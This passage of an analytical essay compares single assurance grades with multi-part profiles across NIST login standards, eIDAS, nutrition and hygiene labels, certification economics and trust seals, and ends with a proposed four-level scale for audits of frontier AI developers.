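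|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | A user customises a page on the Department of Education's website |
| 2 | Some | A beneficiary changes her address with Social Security |
| 3 | High | An attorney sends confidential information to the patent office |
| 4 | Very high | A government pharmacist dispenses a controlled drug |

An agency chose the level by asking what could happen if the wrong person got in. It rated six kinds of harm, including financial loss, injury and the release of sensitive information, and took the lowest level that covered all six. The harm that required the highest level thus determined the result, much as under NIST's high water mark. A release of sensitive information required Level 2 if the harm would be low, Level 3 if moderate and Level 4 if high. If a mistaken identity during a medical procedure could cause serious injury, the transaction needed Level 4 even if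 every other consequence was minimal.

A login's actual level of assurance depended on its weakest part. In Special Publication 800-63, NIST set technical requirements for identity proofing, registration, the passwords or devices people log in with, and the protocols that connect them. Bolten warned that the step with the lowest assurance "may compromise the others" and wanted all the steps to be equally strong.

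An agency's highest-rated risk set the level its login had to meet, and the login met that level only if every part of it did. So a single risk could force an agency to strengthen every part of a login, including parts unrelated to that risk.

A single grade fit the way agencies worked at the time. NIST noted in the last version of the old guidelines, from 2013, that government systems did not separate proofing from issuing credentials. The same office checked a person's documents and gave them their password or card.

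### A strong login for an unknown user

The scale did not suit services that needed only one of the two checks. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Grassi, Garcia and Fenton, 2017), the NIST publication that abolished the four levels, gives the example of an agency website where people record information about their health. The agency may not need to know who they are, but anyone who breaks into an account can read the owner's medical details.

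If a leak of the health data would do moderate harm, the old rules required Level 3, which meant high confidence in the user's identity. Bolten had recognised that it is sometimes enough to know that a visitor is the same person who originally entered the information, but he considered anonymous credentials suitable only for Levels 1 and 2. The agency could therefore make users prove their identity, and then store their names with their health data, or it could offer a login that did not meet the required level. Giving everyone a hardware security key would not have helped, because without the identity check the login would still have been below Level 3.

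Under the 2017 guidelines, the agency considers identity proofing and login security separately. It needs no proofing, because nothing bad happens if someone signs up under a false name. It does need a strong login, because health data leaks if an attacker gets into an account. An executive order also requires more than one authentication factor wherever an agency makes personal data available online, even if nobody has verified that data.

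A website for job applications is a similar case. Applicants upload a résumé and come back later to use it, so the site needs a strong login to protect their personal information. The employer must check a successful candidate's identity before hiring, but the website doesn't need to check every applicant's.

Grassi and colleagues also count excessive identity proofing as a failure in itself, because the agency collects and has to protect information it doesn't need. This is a more serious objection to the single scale than loss of detail, because an agency that wanted better protection against stolen passwords also had to collect more personal data. The extra data created a new risk, so a higher level was not always safer for the user.

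### Three scales in place of one

The new scheme still uses levels, although NIST announced it with the words "Gone are the days of levels of assurance". An agency now chooses an identity assurance level (IAL) and an authenticator assurance level (AAL). It also chooses a federation assurance level (FAL) if another organisation logs the user in, as when a website lets people sign in with an account they have elsewhere. The other organisation sends the website a message, called an assertion, about who has logged in.

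| Level | IAL: who is the user? | AAL: is this the same user? | FAL: can the website trust the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody checks what users say about themselves | One factor, such as a password | The sender signs the message |
| 2 | The provider checks evidence, remotely or in person | Two different factors | The sender also encrypts it for that website |
| 3 | A trained representative checks documents in person | Two factors, including a hardware device that resists fake login sites | The user must also prove possession of a key named in the message |

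The health tracker needs IAL1 and at least AAL2. If it uses an outside login service whose messages contain personal information, it also needs FAL2.

The three scales aren't completely independent. Of the nine possible pairs of IAL and AAL, Grassi and colleagues allow seven. They rule out AAL1 with IAL2 or IAL3, and they allow AAL1 with IAL1 only if the service exposes no personal data.

Part of the improvement came from fixing the old levels, which NIST could have done without splitting the scale. In an FAQ, NIST (2022) explains that proofing at the old Levels 2 and 3 was almost the same. Authentication at Levels 1 and 2 differed mainly in whether a password needed six characters or eight. A system that implemented Level 2 correctly checked people's identities but then protected their accounts with only a password, which the executive order forbids if personal information is involved. Many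 federal systems operated at Level 2.

Grassi and colleagues also expect many systems to have the same number on all three scales. A draft of the guidelines, reproduced in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Determining Levels of Assurance*, converted the old Level 1 to 1 on every scale, and the old Levels 2 and 3 to 2. If a service needs the same number on all three scales, an agency learns little more from the profile than it would from a single level.

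Each of the new numbers still combines several findings. At IAL2, the provider may have checked a person's documents online or in person. It may also have relied on a "trusted referee", such as a notary, to help identify someone with few or no documents. NIST added this route for people such as homeless veterans. A website that receives "IAL2" can't tell from the number which method the provider used. The website may not even learn the user's name, since a provider can confirm that someone is over a certain age without passing on anything else.

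### Vectors of Trust

Some engineers wanted to report more than three numbers. *Vectors of Trust* (Richer and Johansson, 2018), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) specification also known as RFC 8485, begins with a problem like the health tracker's. A whistle-blower may have an anonymous account with a very strong credential, but the lack of identity proofing puts everything they do at a low level. One alternative is to send a complete record of who verified each fact about a user and when, but this can be too much work for simple decisions. Richer and Johansson propose a short code as a compromise.

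The code has up to four kinds of component, each marked by a capital letter: P for identity proofing, C for the credential the user logs in with, M for how the provider manages that credential, and A for how the assertion reaches the website. One of the specification's examples is P1.Cc.Ab, which means the following under the default definitions.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P1 | The user supplied the information, which stays consistent over time and may belong to a pseudonym |
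| Cc | The user logged in with a shared secret, such as a password |
| Ab | The provider signed the assertion and sent it through the user's browser |
| No M | The provider makes no claim about how it manages the credential |

The whistle-blower's code could have the same P1 but Cf, for a sealed hardware token, in place of Cc.

Such a compact code is easy to misread. The specification's main text translates Cc as "proof of shared key", but the appendix gives that meaning to Cd and defines Cc as a shared secret. A website that followed the main text could mistake an ordinary password login for a cryptographic one.

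Most of the default values have no natural order, so they are labelled with letters. For example, nobody has to decide whether a fingerprint is better than a hardware token. A website can send the provider a list of the combinations it will accept, such as "P1.Cb.Cc.Ab or Ce.Ab", and the provider looks for a match. This avoids much of the difficulty of ranking profiles, since the website only has to decide which ones are good enough for its purpose.

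The code doesn't make different schemes comparable. Richer and Johansson criticise the old levels because one group's Level 2 may differ from another's, but they concede that P1 can also mean very different things in different schemes. Every code therefore comes with a web address for its definitions, and a website should reject codes from schemes it doesn't understand. They also expect some schemes to publish a conversion from codes to single levels, for websites that don't need the detail.

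It is unclear how many organisations have adopted the specification. It is still a Proposed Standard, the entry grade for IETF standards, but that status is weak evidence of how widely people use it. Richer and Johansson thank Grassi and Fenton, who wrote NIST's 2017 guidelines with a third author, for their help, but NIST itself has kept to three numbered scales.

### Login.gov

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs Login.gov, which lets people use one account for many federal websites. In 2023, the GSA inspector general's *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov's Compliance with Digital Identity Standards* reported that the service did not comply with NIST's 2017 guidelines, and that GSA knew this and failed to tell its customer agencies. The inspector general had opened the evaluation in April 2022, after GSA's lawyers reported possible misconduct.

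Login.gov fell short of IAL2, the middle level for proofing, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had been planning to use it for applications that required that level. TIGTA (2024), the inspector general for tax administration, reports that the IRS and GSA were supposed to work on a solution to one problem, but their discussions stopped in March 2023 without one. The published report redacts the description of the problem.

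A profile does not prevent false claims, because a provider can claim IAL2 as easily as it could have claimed Level 3. The customers needed someone independent to check the claim. The separate levels did make the failure easier to locate. An agency that needed only a strong login for pseudonymous users had little reason to worry about a shortfall in identity proofing, which would have lowered the grade of the whole login under the old rules.

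NIST lets agencies replace a required measure with another, but they must document the change, and the replacement must address the same risk. For example, NIST explains that an agency can't check more of a person's data against official records instead of comparing their face with the photo on their ID. The extra checks may confirm that the ID is genuine, but they don't show whether the person holding it stole it.

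GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024) still recommended that GSA address technical problems and NIST's guidance. In October 2024, GSA announced that Login.gov was now certified at IAL2, according to Biometric Update's *US congressional investigator specifies Login.gov's persistent technical issues*. But the certified version was optional for customer agencies, so people still couldn't tell from the name "Login.gov" on a website which proofing level applied.

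### The 2025 revision

NIST kept the three scales when it next revised the guidelines, in July 2025. The revision took four years, two drafts and about 6,000 public comments, according to Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025). Many of the changes respond to new technology. They include measures against deepfakes and other forged media, rules for passkeys synchronised between devices, and support for user-controlled digital wallets (NIST, 2025). The revision also sets stricter requirements on fraud during identity proofing and recommends metrics for continuous evaluation.

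The revision also changes how an agency sets its levels. The agency first selects an initial IAL, AAL and, where needed, FAL for each group of users, so one service can have several profiles. It then assesses how those levels would affect privacy, user experience and resistance to current threats. According to NIST, this review may lead the agency to change a level, add protective measures or both, and the agency must document its reasons. Because the levels are now a starting point, they are a less reliable guide to what an agency finally did, and readers have to consult its written statement to find out.

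This flexibility requires more expertise from agencies, and help came late. According to the publication record for *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga et al., 2025), NIST's collection of implementation resources became available only in October 2026. By then, the year that federal policy normally gives agencies to bring existing systems into line with a new NIST publication had already passed.

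### Why the European Union kept one scale

The EU's rules on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, still use a single scale of low, substantial and high. A member state that wants others to recognise its national electronic ID must specify one of these levels. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* (2015) sets the minimum requirements for each.

In recitals reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission said that countries need common requirements so that they agree on what each level means and their systems work together when officials match national levels to European ones.

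For example, an Estonian might want to use her national ID to log in to a Portuguese government website that requires a "substantial" level of assurance. Under eIDAS, Portugal has to accept a recognised foreign ID if its level is at least as high as the one the website requires. With a single scale, this takes one comparison. If each ID had three ratings, the Estonian one might be stronger than required on authentication but weaker on proofing. The law could require an ID to meet a minimum on each scale, so a single scale isn't necessary. But countries would then have to agree on three ratings for each ID, and every website would have to specify three minimums.

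The EU also loses less by combining the ratings. People use these IDs mainly to prove who they are to public bodies, so a service that accepts them usually needs both good identity proofing and a strong login. A pseudonymous health tracker would have little use for them, but the American guidelines have to cover that kind of service as well as tax accounts and benefit claims.

The health tracker example shows that a single scale can force a bad choice on an agency, because none of the four old levels combined a strong login with an unknown user. It doesn't show whether the split also reduced fraud. Comparing fraud before and after 2017 wouldn't show that either, because in the same revision NIST stopped agencies from sending login codes by email and from using pre-registered security questions as a way to log in. Either change could have reduced fraud under the old levels too.

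## Food, hygiene and website labels: how people use single grades

Evidence on how people read grades is much better for groceries than for logins or security chips. Researchers can randomly show some shoppers a single grade and others several ratings, and compare what each group understands and buys.

Nutri-Score, a label that began in France, gives a packaged food one letter on a coloured scale from A (green, the healthiest) to E. The letter comes from a score that adds points for energy, sugar, saturated fat and salt, and subtracts points for fibre, protein, fruit, vegetables and nuts. It is therefore a level with a collapse rule that lets good ingredients offset bad ones. The British traffic-light label is closer to an assurance profile because it colours each nutrient separately as green, amber or red.

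### Ranking pizzas, cakes and cereals

Egnell, Talati and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*, tested five labels on 12,015 people in 12 countries. Participants ranked three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, first with no nutrition information and then with one of the five labels, chosen at random, on the packages.

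The table compares each label with Reference Intakes, the least helpful of the five. An odds ratio of 3.07 means the odds of a larger improvement were about three times as high with Nutri-Score as with Reference Intakes.

| Label | What shoppers see | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One letter, in colour | 3.07 |
| Multiple Traffic Lights | Several nutrients, in colour | 1.77 |
| Health Star Rating | One star rating, without colour coding | 1.37 |
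| Warning symbol | A warning if a nutrient is too high | 1.28 |
| Reference Intakes | Figures for several nutrients | 1 |

Nutri-Score came first in every country, including the United Kingdom, where shoppers already knew the traffic-light labels. It more than tripled the number of correct cake rankings. Combining the ratings into one grade can't fully explain its lead, because the Health Star Rating is also a single grade and did worse than the traffic lights. Colour seems to matter a lot, partly because people notice it. Only 48% of those who saw the warning symbol remembered it, and among participants who remembered their label, the warning symbol moved up to second place.

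Two of the five authors, Serge Hercberg and Chantal Julia, had developed Nutri-Score. The task also suited Nutri-Score, since a question about overall quality is easiest to answer from a label that grades overall quality. A shopper with high blood pressure who wants the pizza with the least salt can't identify it from the letter grade.

### What shoppers bought

In 2016 the French government had to choose between four labels, and it asked researchers to try them in real shops. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which covered 60 supermarkets, with ten randomly chosen for each label and 20 left without one. Research assistants put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products, such as pizzas, pastries, sliced bread and canned ravioli. The researchers analysed about 1.7 million purchases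 that loyalty-card holders made during the trial and in the same weeks of the previous year.

Interviewers also asked shoppers in some of the stores to rank three foods by nutritional quality, once before the trial and once during it. The table shows these answers alongside the change in purchases of the healthiest third of labelled products.

| Label | What shoppers see | Correct rankings, before and during | Purchases of the healthiest third |
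|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One letter | 56% → 89% | +14% |
| SENS | One of four coloured symbols | 65% → 79% | No clear change |
| Nutri-Couleurs | Several nutrients, traffic-light colours | 61% → 28% | +8% (weak evidence) |
| Nutri-Repère | Several nutrients, one colour | 61% → 21% | No clear change |
| None | Nutrition table on the back | 55% → 52% | – |

The single grades did far better on understanding. The two labels with separate nutrients even seemed to confuse people, who had ranked the foods more accurately using the table on the back of the pack. (Egnell and colleagues found that such labels helped, but their participants had no table to start with.) Nutri-Score again had an advantage, because the researchers took the correct ranking from the British scoring system on which Nutri-Score is based.

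Purchases did not follow the same pattern. Shoppers understood SENS fairly well, but it had no clear effect on what they bought. Nutri-Couleurs did badly in the ranking test but came second on purchases, and the difference between it and Nutri-Score could be due to chance. A shopper may be able to avoid a product with a red light for sugar without being able to rank three products correctly.

Even Nutri-Score had a small effect on the whole basket. Shoppers bought more of the healthiest products but no fewer of the unhealthiest. The average nutritional quality of the labelled food they bought improved by only 2.5%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Grades help little when products are similar, and most of the improvement came from fresh prepared foods such as pizzas and quiches, where quality varied most.

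An earlier laboratory experiment tested the same four labels on people who shopped from a catalogue and had to buy some of what they chose. Nutri-Score also came first there, but the labels' effects were on average 17 times as large as in real supermarkets. The laboratory shoppers had just seen the same catalogue without labels and knew that researchers were watching. Supermarket shoppers are often in a hurry and buy what they usually buy.

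This gap affects how far we can rely on the meta-analyses. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (Song, Brown and colleagues, 2021) combined 134 studies, 95% of them from laboratories. Nutri-Score improved the overall healthfulness of purchases by 7.9%, and warnings about individual nutrients by 26%. The results are hard to reconcile, though, because nutrient warnings more than tripled the odds of picking a healthier product compared with no label, but Nutri-Score did better than the warnings on the same outcome when the labels were compared with each other.

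An older meta-analysis of 114 articles, which Dubois and colleagues cite, is less favourable to single grades. Labels that rate individual nutrients had a correlation of 0.079 with healthier choices, compared with 0.023 for summary grades. Neither type of label had a correlation with what people ate that differed reliably from zero. Braesco and Drewnowski (2023), in *Are Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labels Influencing Food Choices and Purchases*, reviewed 65 studies of four labels, including Nutri-Score and the traffic lights, and concluded that none clearly outperformed the others on any outcome.

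The best evidence for a single grade concerns comprehension. People in a hurry can use a well-designed letter grade to rank products, and many of them can't do that from separate ratings. The format has much less effect on whether they then buy something better.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For years, the standard example of a grade that changed behaviour was restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County. In 1998 the county began giving restaurants cards with an A, B or C for hygiene to display to customers. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Many writers on disclosure cited the result as proof that a simple letter grade can protect public health.

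Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reexamined the data and found another likely cause of the fall in admissions. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before the cards appeared. When it ended, admissions fell sharply across the region, including in counties that had not changed their restaurant grading. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties as a placebo test and found the same apparent effect.

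In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They still found a pronounced decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no significant decline compared with the rest of southern California. We would also expect this pattern if the regional outbreak explained the drop. The grades could have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, for instance through restaurant chains, but a comparison between counties can't distinguish that effect from the end of an outbreak.

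The reanalysis doesn't show that the cards failed. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so the numbers vary widely, and Ho and colleagues concede that even their improved methods could miss a substantial benefit. The most famous result in favour of simple grades is therefore unproven, and these data probably can't show whether it is right.

A letter grade also depends on the inspections behind it. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, reports serious flaws in how grading worked in practice. In San Diego, for example, nearly every restaurant got an A, so the grades gave diners little help in comparing restaurants.

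There is better evidence that people react to hygiene information when they see it at the right moment. In San Francisco, the review site Yelp began showing the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study carried out with Yelp and the city, purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to the others. Yelp then added an alert only to the pages of restaurants with poor conditions. The alert contained less information than the score but was harder to overlook, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

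### Why a coarse grade can inform more

Limited attention is one reason to publish less than an assessor knows. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, give another reason that applies even if every buyer reads carefully. A seller who expects a mediocre score may not apply for a voluntary certificate, and then buyers learn nothing about that seller.

Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay one dollar for each point of quality they expect. Each seller knows the quality of their own product, and certification takes time and trouble worth $40 to them.

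If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers above 80 apply. A seller at 80 would get $80 and keep $40 after the cost of certification. Without a certificate, its product would be grouped with the others from 0 to 80, for which buyers pay the average, also $40. A seller below 80 would keep less than $40 with a certificate, so it does better without one.

If the certifier publishes only a pass for products above 50, buyers pay $75 for a product that passes and $25 for any other. The $50 difference exceeds the cost of certification, so every seller with a product above 50 applies. Buyers no longer know the exact quality of the best products, but they know much more about those between 50 and 80.

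| What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Typical error in buyers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Sellers above 80 | 21 points |
| A pass above 50 | Sellers above 50 | 14 points |
| A pass from 40 to 80, exact scores above that | Sellers above 40 | 10 points |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

The scheme in the last row, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honours grading, works best here. They prove that in their model, the most informative scheme is always either honours grading or a plain pass, never exact scores. However, the advantage can be tiny. If certification cost only $10, sellers above 20 would apply for an exact score, which would be much more informative than a plain pass.

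Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, also find that a regulator who wants as much transparency as possible may prefer a less precise signal. But these arguments depend on sellers being free to refuse certification, because a government that can make every seller publish exact figures doesn't need to attract them with a flattering grade. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did.

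The model also has only one dimension of quality, so it supports coarse grades over fine ones but doesn't compare single levels with profiles. It can be extended to profiles, though. A company with good security and poor privacy might accept a certificate that showed only an overall pass but refuse one that also showed its poor privacy rating. In a voluntary scheme, buyers could therefore learn more if certificates showed only the overall pass.

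### What a certifier gains by disclosing little

Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume a certifier who wants to inform the public. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, considers a certifier with no competitors who wants to make money. That certifier may earn the most by revealing only that a product meets a minimal standard.

The same products from 0 to 100 show why, if the certifier's fee is now the only cost of certification. If the certifier passes everything except the very worst products, the average certified product is worth about $50. Nearly every product has a certificate, so buyers assume that one without it is worthless, and each seller will pay almost $50 to be certified. If the certifier published exact scores instead, its most profitable fee would be $25, and only the better half of sellers would pay it. It would then earn $12.50 per seller in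 the market, about a quarter of what it earns from the nearly meaningless pass.

Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But it can also lead to less disclosure when sellers choose who assesses them, as Common Criteria vendors did with laboratories. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate a market where sellers choose what to disclose. They argue that a higher standard for passing would make the market work better. A voluntary AI certificate may therefore use a single pass because that suits the certifier and the companies it certifies, so its popularity with them would be weak evidence that it informs buyers.

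### Effort moves to what the grade counts

Product quality is fixed in these models, but real sellers respond to a grade by changing what they work on. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when someone divides their effort between several tasks and is rewarded for only one, a stronger reward draws effort away from the others.

Suppose a restaurant's staff spend ten hours a week on food safety, split equally between cleaning, which an inspector can check, and making sure nobody cooks while ill, which an inspector rarely sees. If the benefit of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, each contributes about 2.24, for a total of 4.47. The city then introduces a grade based on cleanliness, and the staff move to nine hours of cleaning and one hour on the other task. The benefit of cleaning rises to 3, so the grade improves, but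 the benefit of the other task falls to 1 and the total drops to 4.

Because of the square root, each extra hour on a task helps less than the one before, so the grade could instead have increased the total if staff had been neglecting cleaning. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when important work is hard to measure, it can be better to reward the measurable part only weakly. A grade that decides whether a company may sell is therefore more likely to distort its work than one that buyers treat as advice.

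A profile has the same weakness when it leaves something out. Staff at a restaurant with separate ratings for the kitchen, the fridge and the dining room would still get no credit for sending a sick cook home.

### A trust seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe was a company that sold privacy seals to websites, including those of eBay and Microsoft. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether sites with its seal deserved more trust. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software visited websites, gave each sign-up form its own email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on isolated computers to look for spyware. (Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

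Of 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 popular sites without it. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

His explanation is adverse selection. An honest, well-known shop gains little from a seal, while a dubious one gains a lot because some visitors will trust the seal. If the certifier checks carefully, the dubious shop can't get one. But TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' reports about themselves, and its fees came from those same applicants. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 user complaints since 2003 had led it to require a change at any site.

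Members' quality also seems to have declined over time. None of the 28 sites with a seal in January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the comparison is rough. The pattern fits his suggestion that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which then attracted worse sites.

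TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Its strongest point was that the seal covered only privacy, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replies in effect that users don't know this and take the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Both can be right, in which case the seal, like an EAL, had a narrower official meaning than people read into it.

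A competing seal from BBBOnLine required more checks, and only three of its 287 sites in the sample failed, about 1%. With so few failures, the difference from other sites could be due to chance. The stricter process was also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

Both seals were plain marks, so the format can't explain why one did worse than the other. The comparison shows a limit of the argument for coarse grades. A low standard attracts average firms only if the certifier can measure quality, as Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume. Without real checks, it attracts the untrustworthy firms that most need a seal to look trustworthy.

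### Labels for cameras and routers

Security labels for connected devices are closer to AI certificates, because buyers can't see how secure a device is even after years of use. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore introduced a four-level label in 2020. Level 1 requires basic measures such as unique passwords and software updates, and Level 2 adds secure development practices. At Level 3 a laboratory analyses the device's software, and at Level 4 the laboratory also tries to break into the device.

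Each level includes the ones below it, so a buyer who knows the scale can tell which checks a device has passed. The lower levels mostly add protective measures and the upper ones add independent examination, so the number combines two of the things "level" can mean. It doesn't cover some things that some buyers care about more, such as whether a camera's maker sells data about customers.

Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues tested that kind of detail in *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?* (2021). They showed 1,371 people entries from a proposed nutrition-style label that lists how a device protects and shares data. Participants generally understood which entries meant more risk, and they were more willing to buy a device that did not keep or share their data. But they were not always more willing to buy a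 device they saw as less risky, sometimes because they expected it to be less convenient.

In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (2020), Shane Johnson and colleagues asked people to choose between hypothetical devices with different prices, functions and labels. Participants preferred devices with a security label to those without, unless the label implied weak security. A manufacturer with a poor rating would therefore do better to omit a voluntary label, as Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model predicts.

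The two experiments show that ordinary buyers can make some use of separate ratings when each one has an obvious meaning, like "sells your data", which is much easier to judge than grams of saturated fat. But neither experiment compared Singapore's four levels with a list of attributes, and both asked people what they would do rather than observing what they bought.

### Expert buyers and regulators

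The case for a single grade is weaker for a hospital buying diagnostic software than for a supermarket shopper. The hospital can spend months on the decision, pay specialists to read a report and ask the seller questions. It also knows its own priorities, which the ranking experiments left out because every participant was asked about overall quality. For example, a hospital that treats only adults can disregard a poor rating for children's X-rays.

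But experts do not always read the details available to them. Most of the banks that bought IBM's certified processor did not know that the certificate did not cover the program they ran on it. Government buyers asked for EALs by number, although the security target described the product far better. Staff who must compare 20 bids, or defend a choice to someone senior, have good reasons to want one figure.

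Professional investors use coarse grades too. Credit rating agencies sort borrowers into a limited number of categories, and *Information reliability and welfare*, by Goel and Thakor, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on readers' attention. In their model, an agency wants to please the companies it rates but won't exaggerate beyond a certain point. On a fine scale it could raise a company's rating slightly, but with a few broad categories it would have to move the company up a whole category, which may be more exaggeration than it will accept. The coarse scale therefore limits inflation, although investors lose detail. Goel and Thakor also find that competition between agencies can make ratings coarser, the opposite of Lizzeri's hopeful result.

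Regulators need a threshold, but they can set one for each dimension, as NIST does for logins. The comprehension studies matter more to regulators when the public will see the result, because a profile that is clear to specialists may confuse the public. A certificate can serve both if it has a grade on the front and the separate ratings behind it. EUCC's labels do this in a small way by printing the attack-resistance rating next to the European level.

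The French trial also suggests testing such a design in real tenders, by assigning formats at random and recording which systems the hospitals buy and how those systems perform for their patients. Asking procurement staff which format they prefer, or giving them an exercise with invented products, would probably exaggerate the design's benefits, as laboratory testing did with shoppers.

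## AI Assurance Levels: four grades of confidence in an audit

A hospital can ask the seller of diagnostic software for the ratings behind a grade. The evidence behind an audit of a company that develops frontier AI (the most capable general models) is harder to get. Much of it is commercially sensitive or could help attackers, so outsiders may never see it, but they still need to know how far to trust the auditor's conclusion.

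In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, and more than 30 co-authors proposed grading that trust on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The proposal coincided with the launch of a new think tank, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes frontier AI auditing as independently verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards.

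### What the levels grade

An AI Assurance Level grades the auditor's confidence in the findings, not the safety of the developer. Under the proposal, an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

A small calculation shows why the distinction is useful. Imagine an official who thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious safety problem, and an auditor who reports finding none. If the audit would have caught only a fifth of such problems, the official should still put the chance at about 17%. If it would have caught nine in ten, the chance falls to about 2%. The auditor's finding is the same in both cases, and only the quality of the audit differs. (Brundage and his co-authors describe their levels in words and attach no detection rates to them.)

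Readers may still take a high level as praise for the company, as many did with EALs. The proposal's example conclusions are all favourable, because its authors expect companies to work with auditors and fix problems before the results come out. If that happens, high levels will mostly accompany favourable conclusions.

### From a few weeks to "treaty-grade"

The table gives the authors' estimates from January 2026. The authors call the costs very uncertain, and for the Level 3 and 4 dates they assumed that large investments would begin soon.

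| Level | Duration | Access to models | Access to the company | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Written statements and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the internals, samples of training logs | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
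| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | As Level 3, plus tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Short-notice inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At Level 1, one organisation or a small team runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, tries to get past the safeguards, and interviews a few key people. The auditors might discover that a model can write working code for a cyberattack, or that a company's documents plainly contradict its policies. But they take the company's statements largely at face value and would not learn of a model that nobody mentioned. For example, auditors who tested a system for three weeks might report that they found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel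 cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, this level roughly matches current practice.

Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, check that the model they examine is the one customers use, and compare written procedures with what staff do. These checks can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, and might let an auditor conclude that the company followed its release procedure. The auditors still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They need accreditation, more than one source of income, and a cooling-off period for staff who move between the auditor and the company.

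At Level 3, several accredited auditors can investigate anything that worries them. Someone other than the company must pay them, and an oversight body receives their unredacted reports. With reliable records of computing use, the auditors could confirm that the company hadn't secretly done any large training run. They could still miss a very sophisticated deception, such as one that compromised the monitoring equipment.

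Level 4 is for a company that may be trying hard to cheat. Separate teams make unannounced visits, take samples of hardware apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistle-blowers. They should be able to find even fairly small hidden training runs, though not a method of evasion that no expert had thought of. This level is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. The paper recommends Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

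### Why the authors chose one scale

Much of the proposal is about audits that are correct about one part of a company but mislead people about the rest. An auditor may examine the public model and never see a riskier one that staff use internally. A month after the audit, customers may get a different version from the one audited because someone has changed a filter. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company can also protect its public service well but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where a thief could copy them and run the model without any safeguards.

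These failures are an argument against publishing separate ratings for different parts of a company. A company with excellent product security and poor protection for its model weights would want to advertise its product security rating. The authors therefore ask auditors to judge the company as a whole, covering its models, computing hardware and management. The level indicates how well the auditors could do that.

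A single scale also helps match the cost of an audit to the stakes, as SILs do for safety work. A regulator can write "Level 2" into a rule more easily than a long list of access rights. Accountants already distinguish similarly between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance.

The level is meant to be read alongside other information. Auditors would have to list the assumptions under which their findings apply to the whole company, and leave records that others could use to check or repeat the work. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. Slow-changing matters such as safety culture would need an in-depth review once or twice a year, and fast-changing ones would need continuous monitoring. At Level 3, a certification would automatically lose force after a material change. These safeguards would address many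 of the complaints about old EAL certificates, provided that people read the assumptions as well as the level.

### An audit that fits two levels

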